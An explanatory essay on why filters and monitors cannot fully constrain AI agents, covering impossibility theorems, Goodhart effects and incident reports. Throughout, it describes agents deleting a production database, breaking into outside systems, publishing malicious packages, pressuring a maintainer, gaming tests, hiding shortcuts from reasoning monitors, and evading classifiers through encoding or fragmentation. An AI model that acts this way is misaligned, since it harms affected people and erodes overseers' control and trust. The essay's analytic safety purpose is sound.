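Monitoring works best when a provider can respond before an attack does much harm. It is less useful if the first successful attack empties an account or deletes the only copy of a file. In June 2026, Willison discussed an assistant that had survived 6,000 public attempts at prompt injection. He wrote on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) that training against such attacks seems to make them much harder to carry out. He still advised against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed even after 6,000 failed attempts.

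## Is there a proven limit on what filters can catch?

Testing a filter can reveal things it misses, but not whether a better filter could catch everything. Several theorems prove that, under certain conditions, no filter can be perfect, but some of those conditions don't hold for the agents people use.

### Programs that contradict their own checker

A checker can always determine whether an agent's script contains the word "delete", because it only has to search the text. To determine whether the script will delete the customer records, it has to predict the script's behaviour. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can correctly answer a question about behaviour for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable.

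Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, gave a short proof for one such question. He defined a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose somebody had a virus detector that was always right. A programmer could then write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the detector predicts:

| Detector's verdict on the program | What the program then does | Is the verdict right? |
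|---|---|---|
| It is a virus | Infects nothing | No |
| It is not a virus | Infects another program | No |

The detector is wrong either way, so no detector can always be right. Watching what programs do doesn't solve the problem, because Cohen's definition of a virus includes harmless programs, such as a compiler that compiles a new version of itself.

It might seem that only such perverse programs escape detection. The computer scientist David Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), gives a different proof, in which the program never mentions the detector. It starts from Alan Turing's discovery in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever finish. Take any program P and build a second program that does two things:

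1. It runs P, sending any changes P makes to files to a throwaway copy.
2. If P finishes, it infects a real file.

The second program is a virus only if P finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore reveal whether P finishes, and Turing showed that no program can do that for every P. The same argument works if step 2 deletes the customer records, so it also applies to an agent's scripts.

### Why partial detectors still work

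These proofs rule out a checker that is right about every possible program, but not one that is right about nearly all the programs people run. Cohen pointed out that a detector can be built to catch any particular virus, although some other virus can evade that detector.

The proofs also assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a checker could run a program until it either finished or repeated a state. But a computer with only 16 kilobytes of memory has $2^{131{,}072}$ possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits (Evans mistakenly gives 81), so this method is impractical.

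Choosing which errors to accept is more useful. A checker can avoid misses by blocking every script it can't prove safe. The number of harmless scripts it blocks then depends on how complicated the scripts are. Evans notes, for example, that a program that never jumps back to an earlier instruction always finishes. The delivery agent that can only look up a parcel by number doesn't write programs, so Rice's theorem sets no limit on checking its requests.

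*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a general version of this for language models that can produce any finite text. A guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a policy against printing one particular password, at least if the policy covers only the exact string, but not for a policy against printing programs that would delete someone's files.

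For a policy that fails the test, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. If it wrongly blocked only a finite number, its developer could list those as exceptions and have a perfect guard. This may do little harm in practice, because those outputs could all be ones that nobody wants.

Evans also points out that the proofs don't apply to software that changes what a suspicious program can do. For example, a program that can write only to the throwaway copy in his proof can't infect a real file, so nobody has to work out whether it is a virus.

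### Text that depends on its reader

Most of a chatbot's replies aren't programs, and they have a maximum length, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) looked for a limit that does apply. They started by observing that encrypting a forbidden text doesn't make it acceptable if the reader can decrypt it, so whether a reply is permissible depends partly on what its reader knows.

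The proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter checks only the reply and has no information about which codes the user knows. For any forbidden text and any permitted text, such as a list of train times, some reversible code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. If the user knows that code, they can decode the list of train times into the forbidden text, so the filter should block the list. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text, so the filter must either block everything or allow everything.

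The mathematics is sound, but the standard is extreme, because it forbids any text that could be a coded message to somebody. By that standard, a post office couldn't deliver a single letter. A real filter has to judge how likely a hidden meaning is, and here the attacker has some difficulties that the proof ignores:

- Someone who designs a code to turn one particular recipe into one particular list of train times must already have the recipe.
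- A code that works on text the user hasn't seen usually produces gibberish, which a filter can block.
- The user has to explain the code to the model, and a check on the request may notice.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover a check that reads the request and the reply together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier later did. They also accept that models in 2023 made too many mistakes to apply every code, though they expected tools such as code interpreters to help. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 was still much less accurate when it encoded its answers.

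### Permitted pieces, forbidden whole

A user can also get forbidden content without any code. Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden text $w$ as

$$w = S(e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n)$$

where each $e_i$ is a permissible piece and $S$ is the structure that puts the pieces together. If the user requests each piece in a separate conversation, a filter that checks one conversation at a time never sees the whole. Isaac Asimov used the same idea as a loophole in his fictional laws of robotics. Several robots each do something that seems innocent, and together they poison a person.

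How much this matters depends on what the user already knows. Every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but someone who knows the right order doesn't need the model. The risk is greater when how to combine the pieces is common knowledge and the pieces themselves are hard to produce. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers have to assess the risk case by case. They add that a tool may combine the pieces itself, which makes the problem more serious for agents, such as the office agent with the salary spreadsheet.

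In the worst case they consider, a system with only two permitted replies can still convey any text, one yes-or-no answer at a time. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 questions. This proves that no filter that checks each reply separately can stop every leak, but a provider that counts requests would almost certainly notice that many.

Glukhov and colleagues argue that developers should treat the matter as a security problem, using access controls and monitoring users. They call using language models to detect forbidden meaning "fundamentally misguided". That criticism now looks too harsh, since Anthropic's classifiers stopped most attacks in a static test, but their advice to limit what users and tools can reach doesn't depend on it.

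### A puzzle the filter has no time to solve

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on what filters can catch. The limit requires only that the filter do much less computing than the model, so it holds even when the text looks normal and the user and the model share no secret. Developers usually want the filter to do much less computing anyway, because it has to check every request without adding much cost or delay.

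The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) compares such a puzzle to a box that nobody can open before a set time. The sender can lock a message inside quickly, but anyone else needs a long series of calculations to get it out. Each calculation needs the previous result, so using more computers doesn't help. If a filter has one second for each request and the model has a minute, the model can read a message locked in a puzzle that takes 30 seconds to solve, but the filter can't.

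Ball and colleagues also prove that an attacker can hide the locked box in a prompt that no sufficiently fast filter can tell from an innocent one. Such a filter therefore can't block every prompt that contains a locked box without also blocking innocent prompts.

This result rests on three main assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Nobody has proved this, but cryptographers have several plausible designs, including one based on a problem that they believe even quantum computers can't solve quickly.
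- Innocent prompts are varied enough to hide something in.
- The filter has to let most innocent prompts through, since one that blocks everything would trivially succeed.

If the model's builder cooperates with the attacker, for instance by giving the model and the attacker a shared secret key, the limit extends to every filter that can't break the encryption, even one that does more computing than the model. Someone who downloads a model from a supplier they don't trust might worry about this case. Ball and colleagues also extend their results to some filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

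Ball and colleagues' result for output filters covers replies whose harm is hard to judge, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain kinds of client. In their proof, the harm eventually appears, but revealing it takes far more computing than the filter can do. The filter fails even if it does more computing than the model. They note that an output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise, so this result has little bearing on a reply that openly insults someone or prints a password.

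### Some models or every model?

Quanta Magazine reports that the results "should always hold for any filter-based alignment system". Gluch, who co-wrote the theorem, was more careful in an MIT lecture. *Lecture 18* (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026) explains that the theorem starts with an honest model and shows that somebody could build a malicious version that defeats the filter. It doesn't show that any model now in use is vulnerable. The malicious version, which no ordinary developer would build on purpose, behaves normally except when a prompt contains a locked box. It then opens the box and obeys the instructions inside.

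Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a revised version of the 2025 paper, reply that an outsider who can't look inside a model needs a filter that works for all models. One counterexample is enough to show that no such filter exists. This is a good argument about regulators, and Ball and colleagues conclude that government auditors should have access to a model's internals. It is less persuasive about a company that filters its own model, because the company needs a filter for only that model and can look inside it. Anthropic's newest system reads the model's activations, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, though that doesn't guarantee that the system works.

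The theorem also requires a very large difference in computing effort. For a model that takes $t$ steps, it rules out filters that take far fewer than

$$t^{\varepsilon}$$

steps, where $\varepsilon$ is some constant between 0 and 1. If $t$ were a million and $\varepsilon$ were one half, the theorem would cover only filters that take far fewer than 1,000 steps. A filter with a tenth of the model's budget would take 100,000 steps and escape it. Stronger assumptions about particular puzzles could narrow this gap. Still, the theorem doesn't establish the revised paper's conclusion that spending on safety "must match or exceed" spending on capability. It shows that much weaker filters fail for some models, which leaves open how a filter with half the model's budget would do.

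The main theorem also doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model. Gluch and colleagues doubt that this exception helps much. They ask why developers wouldn't replace the model with such a filter if it is trustworthy, and note that someone would have to align it first if it isn't. The filter might also be vulnerable to attacks aimed at it. These concerns are reasonable, but they aren't proofs, and developers do sometimes use one strong model to check another.

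Ball and colleagues concede that their malicious model is contrived, but they argue in the 2025 paper that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial at first and later led to real attacks. In their example, thieves stole more than $60 million in 2016 from programs on Ethereum, a platform for digital money, by exploiting a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. This is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but one example can't show how often contrived weaknesses lead to real attacks, since people forget the ones that never mattered.

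Some evidence suggests that the weakness is real. Inspired by the theorem, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues got forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots in October 2025 by exploiting the difference in power between filter and model. Fairoze told Quanta Magazine that they hadn't used any actual cryptography. A somewhat stronger filter might therefore stop their attack, while no fast filter could stop the one in the theorem.

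The revised paper also reports that two publicly available filters let through 34% and 79% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, with no added disguise. These results show that the filters were weak but don't prove that they had reached a mathematical limit, because a better filter might have caught the same prompts.

Others have since used the theorems more broadly. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites them as evidence that monitoring a model in use faces fundamental limits. It also acknowledges that computational limits on verifying alignment don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

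### Can one system think and another judge?

Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment". They mean that adding an outside judge cannot make a powerful, untrusted model safe. The theorems support this if "safe" means a guarantee that holds for every model. They don't show that an outside judge is useless, or that a system trained to do its own judging would judge well.

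This conclusion conflicts with the proposal for an outside judge in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and make predictions, but would have no goals and take no actions. As a guardrail, it would estimate the harm an agent's proposed action might do, and block the action if the estimate passed a threshold. An ordinary classifier works in a similar way, but Bengio and colleagues hope that a system without goals would have no reason to deceive anyone.

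Ball and colleagues object that, given their result on output filters, even a judge more powerful than the agent could miss some dangerous outputs. They also ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all if the guardrail must be as intelligent as the agent it oversees, as Bengio and colleagues accept.

One possible answer is that the two systems do different jobs. A Scientist AI could predict the effects of a plan without being able to carry it out, so it wouldn't replace an agent that books flights or repairs software. If it were as intelligent as the agent, it would still need a lot of computing power, which supports Ball and colleagues' point about computation.

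The objection about missed outputs is correct, but Bengio and colleagues didn't promise a perfect guardrail. They call theirs "a valuable line of defense" and say more research is needed on whether it could guarantee safety, especially if the agent hides its goals. They suspect that stronger guarantees would require constraints on the agent's design, and suggest building the agent from a Scientist AI. That is fairly close to what Ball and colleagues want, since the agent would no longer be an untrusted system checked by a separate judge.

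A sharper disagreement is over whether a judge must be able to act. Ball and colleagues argue that in some situations, carrying out an action may be the only way to find out how harmful it is. If the action is deleting the only copy of a file, that test would destroy the file. A trial run on a duplicate would answer the question safely, and the judge wouldn't need any goals of its own to learn from the result. A business plan whose effects take years to appear can't be tested this way, because there is no duplicate of the world to try it on.

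## What happens when the agent itself looks for a way round?

The theorems about filters involve someone who sets out to beat the filter, such as a programmer who writes a virus that does the opposite of what the detector predicts. An agent can also get past a check when nobody wants it to. It needs only a goal, a range of possible actions, and a tendency to try another when one fails.

### The next best action

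Suppose a disk is full and a user asks an agent to free some space. The agent compares five actions by how many gigabytes each would free by the next morning. The developer has added one rule to protect the company's only backups: never delete anything in the backup folder.

| Action | Score (GB freed) | Effect on the backups | Does the rule block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups | 90 | Lost | Yes |
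| Overwrite the backups with empty files | 89 | Lost | No |
| Move the backups to a temporary folder that the computer empties at night | 88 | Lost by morning | No |
| Remove old installation files | 12 | None | No |
| Ask the user what can go | 0 | None | No |

The rule makes the agent overwrite the backups instead of deleting them. The agent gets one gigabyte less as a result, but the company still loses its backups. If the developer adds a rule against overwriting, the agent moves the backups to the temporary folder. The agent turns to the old installation files only after the developer adds a third rule.

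In symbols, the agent picks the action $a$ that gives

$$\max_{a \in A \setminus B} S(a)$$

where $A$ is the set of possible actions, $B$ is the set of blocked ones and $S$ is the score. A rule adds to $B$ but leaves $S$ unchanged, and nothing in $S$ reflects the value of the backups.

The top three actions both score well and do harm because the backups take up most of the disk. When score and harm share a cause, the next best action is likely to be harmful too. Otherwise, one rule may be enough. For example, if the old installation files had taken up 89.5 gigabytes, the agent would have removed them as soon as the first rule applied.

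The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". The Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI system whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, and they penalise every drug on the official list. It then plans to invent a new drug, to build a separate machine that administers heroin, to pay people to do it, and finally to advertise. Once the programmers have penalised all of these, it goes back to taking out the rubbish, so anyone who tested it then would think the fixes had worked. When it becomes more capable still, it plans to alter people's brains directly.

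According to Arbital, the problem arises only if the system chooses actions by searching for ones that achieve a goal, and has too many possible actions for anyone to check them all. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer who forbids the centre square can look at the other eight and confirm that none is equivalent to it. The programmers must also be unable to state exactly what they want. A chess program doesn't need endless patches, because the rules define a win. A delivery agent with one tool is closer to tic-tac-toe than a coding agent is, because a coding agent has hundreds of commands that can read a file.

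Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied under the article that a system built to maximise something, with penalties added for bad solutions, looked "totally doomed", but he didn't expect sensible people to build one. Today's agents partly fit that expectation. A language model doesn't consult a table of scores as it works, and it can usually infer that someone who forbids deleting the backups also wouldn't want them overwritten. But developers use scores to train these models, and companies give them lists of prohibitions. So how often an agent looks for the nearest unblocked action has to be measured, and it varies a great deal between models.

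### When passing the check becomes the target

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them to control what they describe. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) illustrates it with a campaign against rats in French-colonial Hanoi. The government paid a bounty for each rat's tail, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

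Developers use a filter's verdict as a measure of whether a command is harmless. The measure is fairly good as long as nobody chooses commands for their ability to pass. An agent that tries variations until one gets through is choosing them that way, even if it has no notion of beating a filter.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four ways in which a measure and a goal come apart. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them, and each can apply to an agent:

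- **Regressional:** The measure is an imperfect guide, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing the largest error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The command that looks safest to a filter may just be the one it misjudges most.
- **Extremal:** The measure tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Code that passes more tests is usually better code, but code that passes every test may have been written to recognise the tests.
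- **Causal:** The measure and the goal go together, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Requests that destroy files often contain the word "delete", and rewording the request doesn't save the files.
- **Adversarial:** Somebody games the measure on purpose, like the rat catchers.

People who worry about filters usually have the adversarial kind in mind. The other three need no opponent.

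How bad this gets depends on how often the measure makes very large errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as $M = G + D$, where $G$ is the goal and $D$ is the discrepancy between the goal and the measure. When very large discrepancies are rare enough, a high $M$ usually means a high $G$. When the discrepancy has a long tail, so that huge errors are uncommon but not negligible, the highest values of $M$ can come mostly from $D$. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the shape of this tail determines whether pushing the measure further is useless for the goal (a weak Goodhart's law) or harmful to it (a strong one). For filters, this suggests that a few enormous gaps matter more than many small mistakes, because a search tends to end up in the gaps.

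### Following the letter of the task

Specification gaming is when an AI system follows the letter of its instructions but not the intent, as *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) puts it. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a classic example, a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than the average human player.

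In another classic case, the biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copy themselves and mutate, and he wanted to filter out mutations that made them copy faster. After each mutation, his system ran the new program in a separate test and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. The copying rate rose anyway, because the programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test's inputs, so they passed. After Ofria changed the inputs to match those outside the test, programs evolved that copied faster only some of the time, at random, and enough of them passed. Mutation and selection got programs past the filter both times, even though the programs couldn't reason or plan and nobody was attacking it.

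Language models game their tasks too. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five leading models the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, reports something similar in the company's training records. In about 2% of episodes late in the training of Claude Mythos 5, the model recognised a constraint in its reasoning, justified breaking it, and then broke it. Across the flagged episodes, the most common justification, at 42%, was that the tests wouldn't check. In one episode, the model noted that restarting a program was technically a violation, but that the grading covered only the final file.

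### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS sells software to car rental businesses. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent found that its credentials didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, without asking anyone. The volume held the live customer database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused 30 hours of disruption.

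The founder, Jer Crane, blamed both the agent and Railway, whose system erased the backups along with the database, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, the agent had found an access token that was more powerful than the company had realised, and the data was eventually recovered. Some of the details come from the chatbot's own account of what it did, so The Verge advises caution about them.

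The agent deleted the database with a single request to Railway's API, an interface through which programs manage the service over the web. The database was on another company's computers, so the agent didn't need any of the usual commands for deleting files. Even if PocketOS had completed its denylist of shell commands with the 54 or so deletion commands that a typical list lacks, the request would have gone through. Blocking every program that can send web requests would have prevented the deletion, but a coding agent uses such programs constantly.

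No safety check had refused the agent anything. It removed the volume to get past mismatched credentials, so the case was partly a mistake and partly overeagerness, much like that of the agent in Anthropic's log that met an authentication error and began searching for other credentials.

### One obstacle after another

The incidents in Anthropic's September assessment lasted much longer. In four cases, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

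In the worst case, Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. After failing to find a way to pay for a number, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

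PyPI's denylist of email providers had a gap. The model found the gap while working on an unrelated exercise, and no human had told it to look there.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in any of the four cases, and no goal beyond the exercise. It did find recklessness, meaning the models kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, and biased reasoning, meaning they explained away signs that they were on the real internet. An agent can therefore do serious damage without intending to deceive.

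Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything. That is reasonable for the specific attacks but less so for the underlying tendency. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 ordinary programming tasks that couldn't be completed without crossing a sandbox boundary, the model tried to cross it in 59% of runs.

Anthropic also tested whether auto mode, its classifier for tool calls, would have stopped three of the incidents.

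| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | What the model did after a block |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried similar actions, which auto mode blocked again |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real target |
| An unreleased research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

These follow-up tests were limited, but they suggest that how well a check works depends on the agent. A refusal usually ended Opus 4.7's attack, but Mythos 5 often tried to get around it. Anthropic saw Mythos 5 make only simple changes after a block and expects the classifier would have stopped the model overall, partly because three refusals in a row bring in a person.

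Another of Anthropic's monitors read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. It flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. This supports the decision to keep an agent's explanations away from the auto mode classifier. But hiding the reasoning can also make a monitor miss harmful behavior. The same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing.

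### What the agent says and what it does

In July 2026, AISI ran security exercises on Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual safeguards off. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

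AISI had set up some of the tasks wrongly, leaving no apparent solution. It told Cyber Daily that this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The disk example would work the same way if there were no old installation files to remove, because every action that freed space would then destroy the backups.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model attacked because it misunderstood the situation. They used these steps:

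1. They took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 would have had just before it submitted the malicious code.
2. They edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.
3. They let the model continue, with simulated tools so that nothing could reach the internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

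After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. Five of the six other models in this comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The prohibition still had a large effect, whereas evidence alone had none. A developer would normally put such a rule in the system prompt, where it might work better.

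Anthropic got a somewhat different result for its own Mythos 5 incident. Hints that the internet was real again made little difference, but unambiguous proof made the model stop. The two experiments used different incidents and edits, so their results don't directly conflict. In both, moderately strong evidence changed what the model said more than what it did. A developer therefore can't test an agent's restraint just by asking it whether an action would be wrong.

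Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated exercises to see how common such attacks are. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both recorded zero attacks, but they gave different reasons for holding back. Opus 5.5 mostly did so because an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, according to its written reasoning. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same attitude as GPT-5.5 might get past those obstacles, which may be one reason GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra attacked more often.

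### Penalising the written reasoning

If a model writes about cheating before it cheats, an obvious fix is to penalise those thoughts during training. The penalty acts as a filter on the model's reasoning, and training searches for ways past it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a small training run, separate from any product, in which such a penalty reached the model's written reasoning (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Over the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, but features of the answers associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

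Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 were silent and 89 open. By the end there would be 126, with 46 silent and 80 open. The silent shortcuts would have more than quadrupled, but somebody who read only the reasoning would see a small improvement, because the open ones would have fallen from 89 to 80.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the model's reasoning was no longer exposed to the penalty. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. This was one small run, and the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. Goodhart's law would predict the direction of the effect, since the developers wanted less cheating but the penalty measured talk about cheating.

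### Can training change what an agent tries?

Models differ widely in how often they push against whatever contains them, and newer ones are often much better. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. In the disk example, this kind of progress amounts to changing the scores instead of adding rules, so that destroying the backups is no longer attractive.

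These models differ in many ways, so we can't tell which change in training caused the fall. Anthropic's September assessment has a more controlled comparison. The company trained one version of Mythos 5 with some tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where it rewarded the model only for accepting failure, and another version without these tasks. It released the version without them because staff found it more usable, a decision it now calls a mistake.

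In a later experiment, Anthropic resumed training from a midway point with a wider set of such tasks. Another model then scored each version's reasoning for bias, from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 in the released Mythos 5, and 2.8 in the version with the extra tasks. Anthropic had also penalised the released version for asking unnecessary questions, so the tasks may not account for the whole difference. But both versions started from the same partly trained model, so comparing them gives better evidence than comparing separate products.

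How a model learns to behave also seems to matter. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that training older Claude models directly on cases resembling a test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite unlike being tempted to misbehave. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped. Training on examples of forbidden behaviour therefore seems to share a weakness with denylists, because it covers little beyond the listed cases, while reasons can also apply to cases nobody listed.

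### Models that suspect a test

These encouraging results come from tests, and models increasingly suspect when they are being tested. In AISI's 100 exercises, Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. Mythos 5.2 voices such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

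A different suspicion, that the surroundings are fake, can make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, but only after stating that their surroundings were fake, which was true. They might behave better in real surroundings, but Mythos 5 had wrongly reached the same conclusion on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has stated that it is in a simulation.

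## What works better than filtering, and what does it cost?

An agent that keeps trying alternatives will sooner or later find one that a check allows. It is more reliable to make the damage impossible, or at least small, whatever the agent reads or writes. In databases, for example, parameterised queries stop SQL injection without anyone having to recognise an attack. The same fix may not work for language models.

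### Why the database cure doesn't carry over

David C thinks a language model will probably never reliably separate commands from data, because it processes both as text for predicting the next token. Developers can mark some of the text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but he sees these methods as adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler was also a confused deputy, but a better design could have fixed it. For a language model, David C advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what those can do. The worst case is the damage an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the agent has. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, he suggests that the job may not suit a language model.

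Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this argument into a theorem. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, and the word "send" becomes the same list whether the user or a stranger wrote it. Suppose an ideal observer sees some of the model's internal numbers and has to guess whether they came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

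$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce the same range of numbers equally often and 1 if their numbers never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the ideal observer is wrong 1% of the time.

The formula is standard. The weak point is Pant and colleagues' unproven assumption that an overlap exists deeper inside the model, where each token's numbers also reflect its context. Their other argument, that no finite amount of training can guarantee the same behaviour for every possible rewording or encoding of a text, is harder to dispute. Their theorem doesn't cover systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or systems in which outside software decides whether a tool may run, but it does cover today's ordinary chatbots and agents.

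### Can training or architecture create a boundary?

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence for a boundary inside the model. The program around the model labels each token by its source, marking the user's request as trusted and tool results as untrusted. An attacker can't change these labels through the text they write.

The labels then affect the model's attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Shilov and colleagues give every head a few gates, each of which multiplies the head's attention to one kind of token by a number between 0 and 1, set during training. A head that mainly follows instructions can learn to almost ignore untrusted text, while a head that copies facts can still attend to it. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the method trains only 46,080 numbers.

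The gates were compared with SecAlign, which trains the model itself to ignore planted instructions. The adaptive attacker was another language model that had learned from its own successes and failures.

| Model and attack | No defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, best adaptive attacker | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, fixed attacks | 16% | 5% | 0% |
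| Llama-3.3-70B, best adaptive attacker | 99% | 82% | 1% |

All three versions of GPT-OSS-20B looked perfect on the static test. The gates also did less harm to the model's ordinary abilities than SecAlign did. On difficult exam questions with five worked examples in the prompt, Llama's score fell from 56% to 16% with SecAlign but only to 55% with the gates.

An attacker who could see inside the model did better. Shilov and colleagues developed an attack against the gates that got through in half of the test cases, although it took about three times as much computing as without the gates. This success fits the theory, because a gate never closes completely, so untrusted text always keeps a little influence. The 10% may also be too low, because the attacker trained against the gated model succeeded so rarely that it had little to learn from, and because the inventors of the defence ran the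 tests.

Even a perfect boundary would leave two problems, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, other companies and several universities. First, people often want an agent to follow instructions it finds during a task, such as those on a web page that explains how to use a new service. Second, a stranger can mislead an agent without giving it any instruction, by supplying false information such as a wrong bank account number on an invoice.

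### No more authority than the stranger

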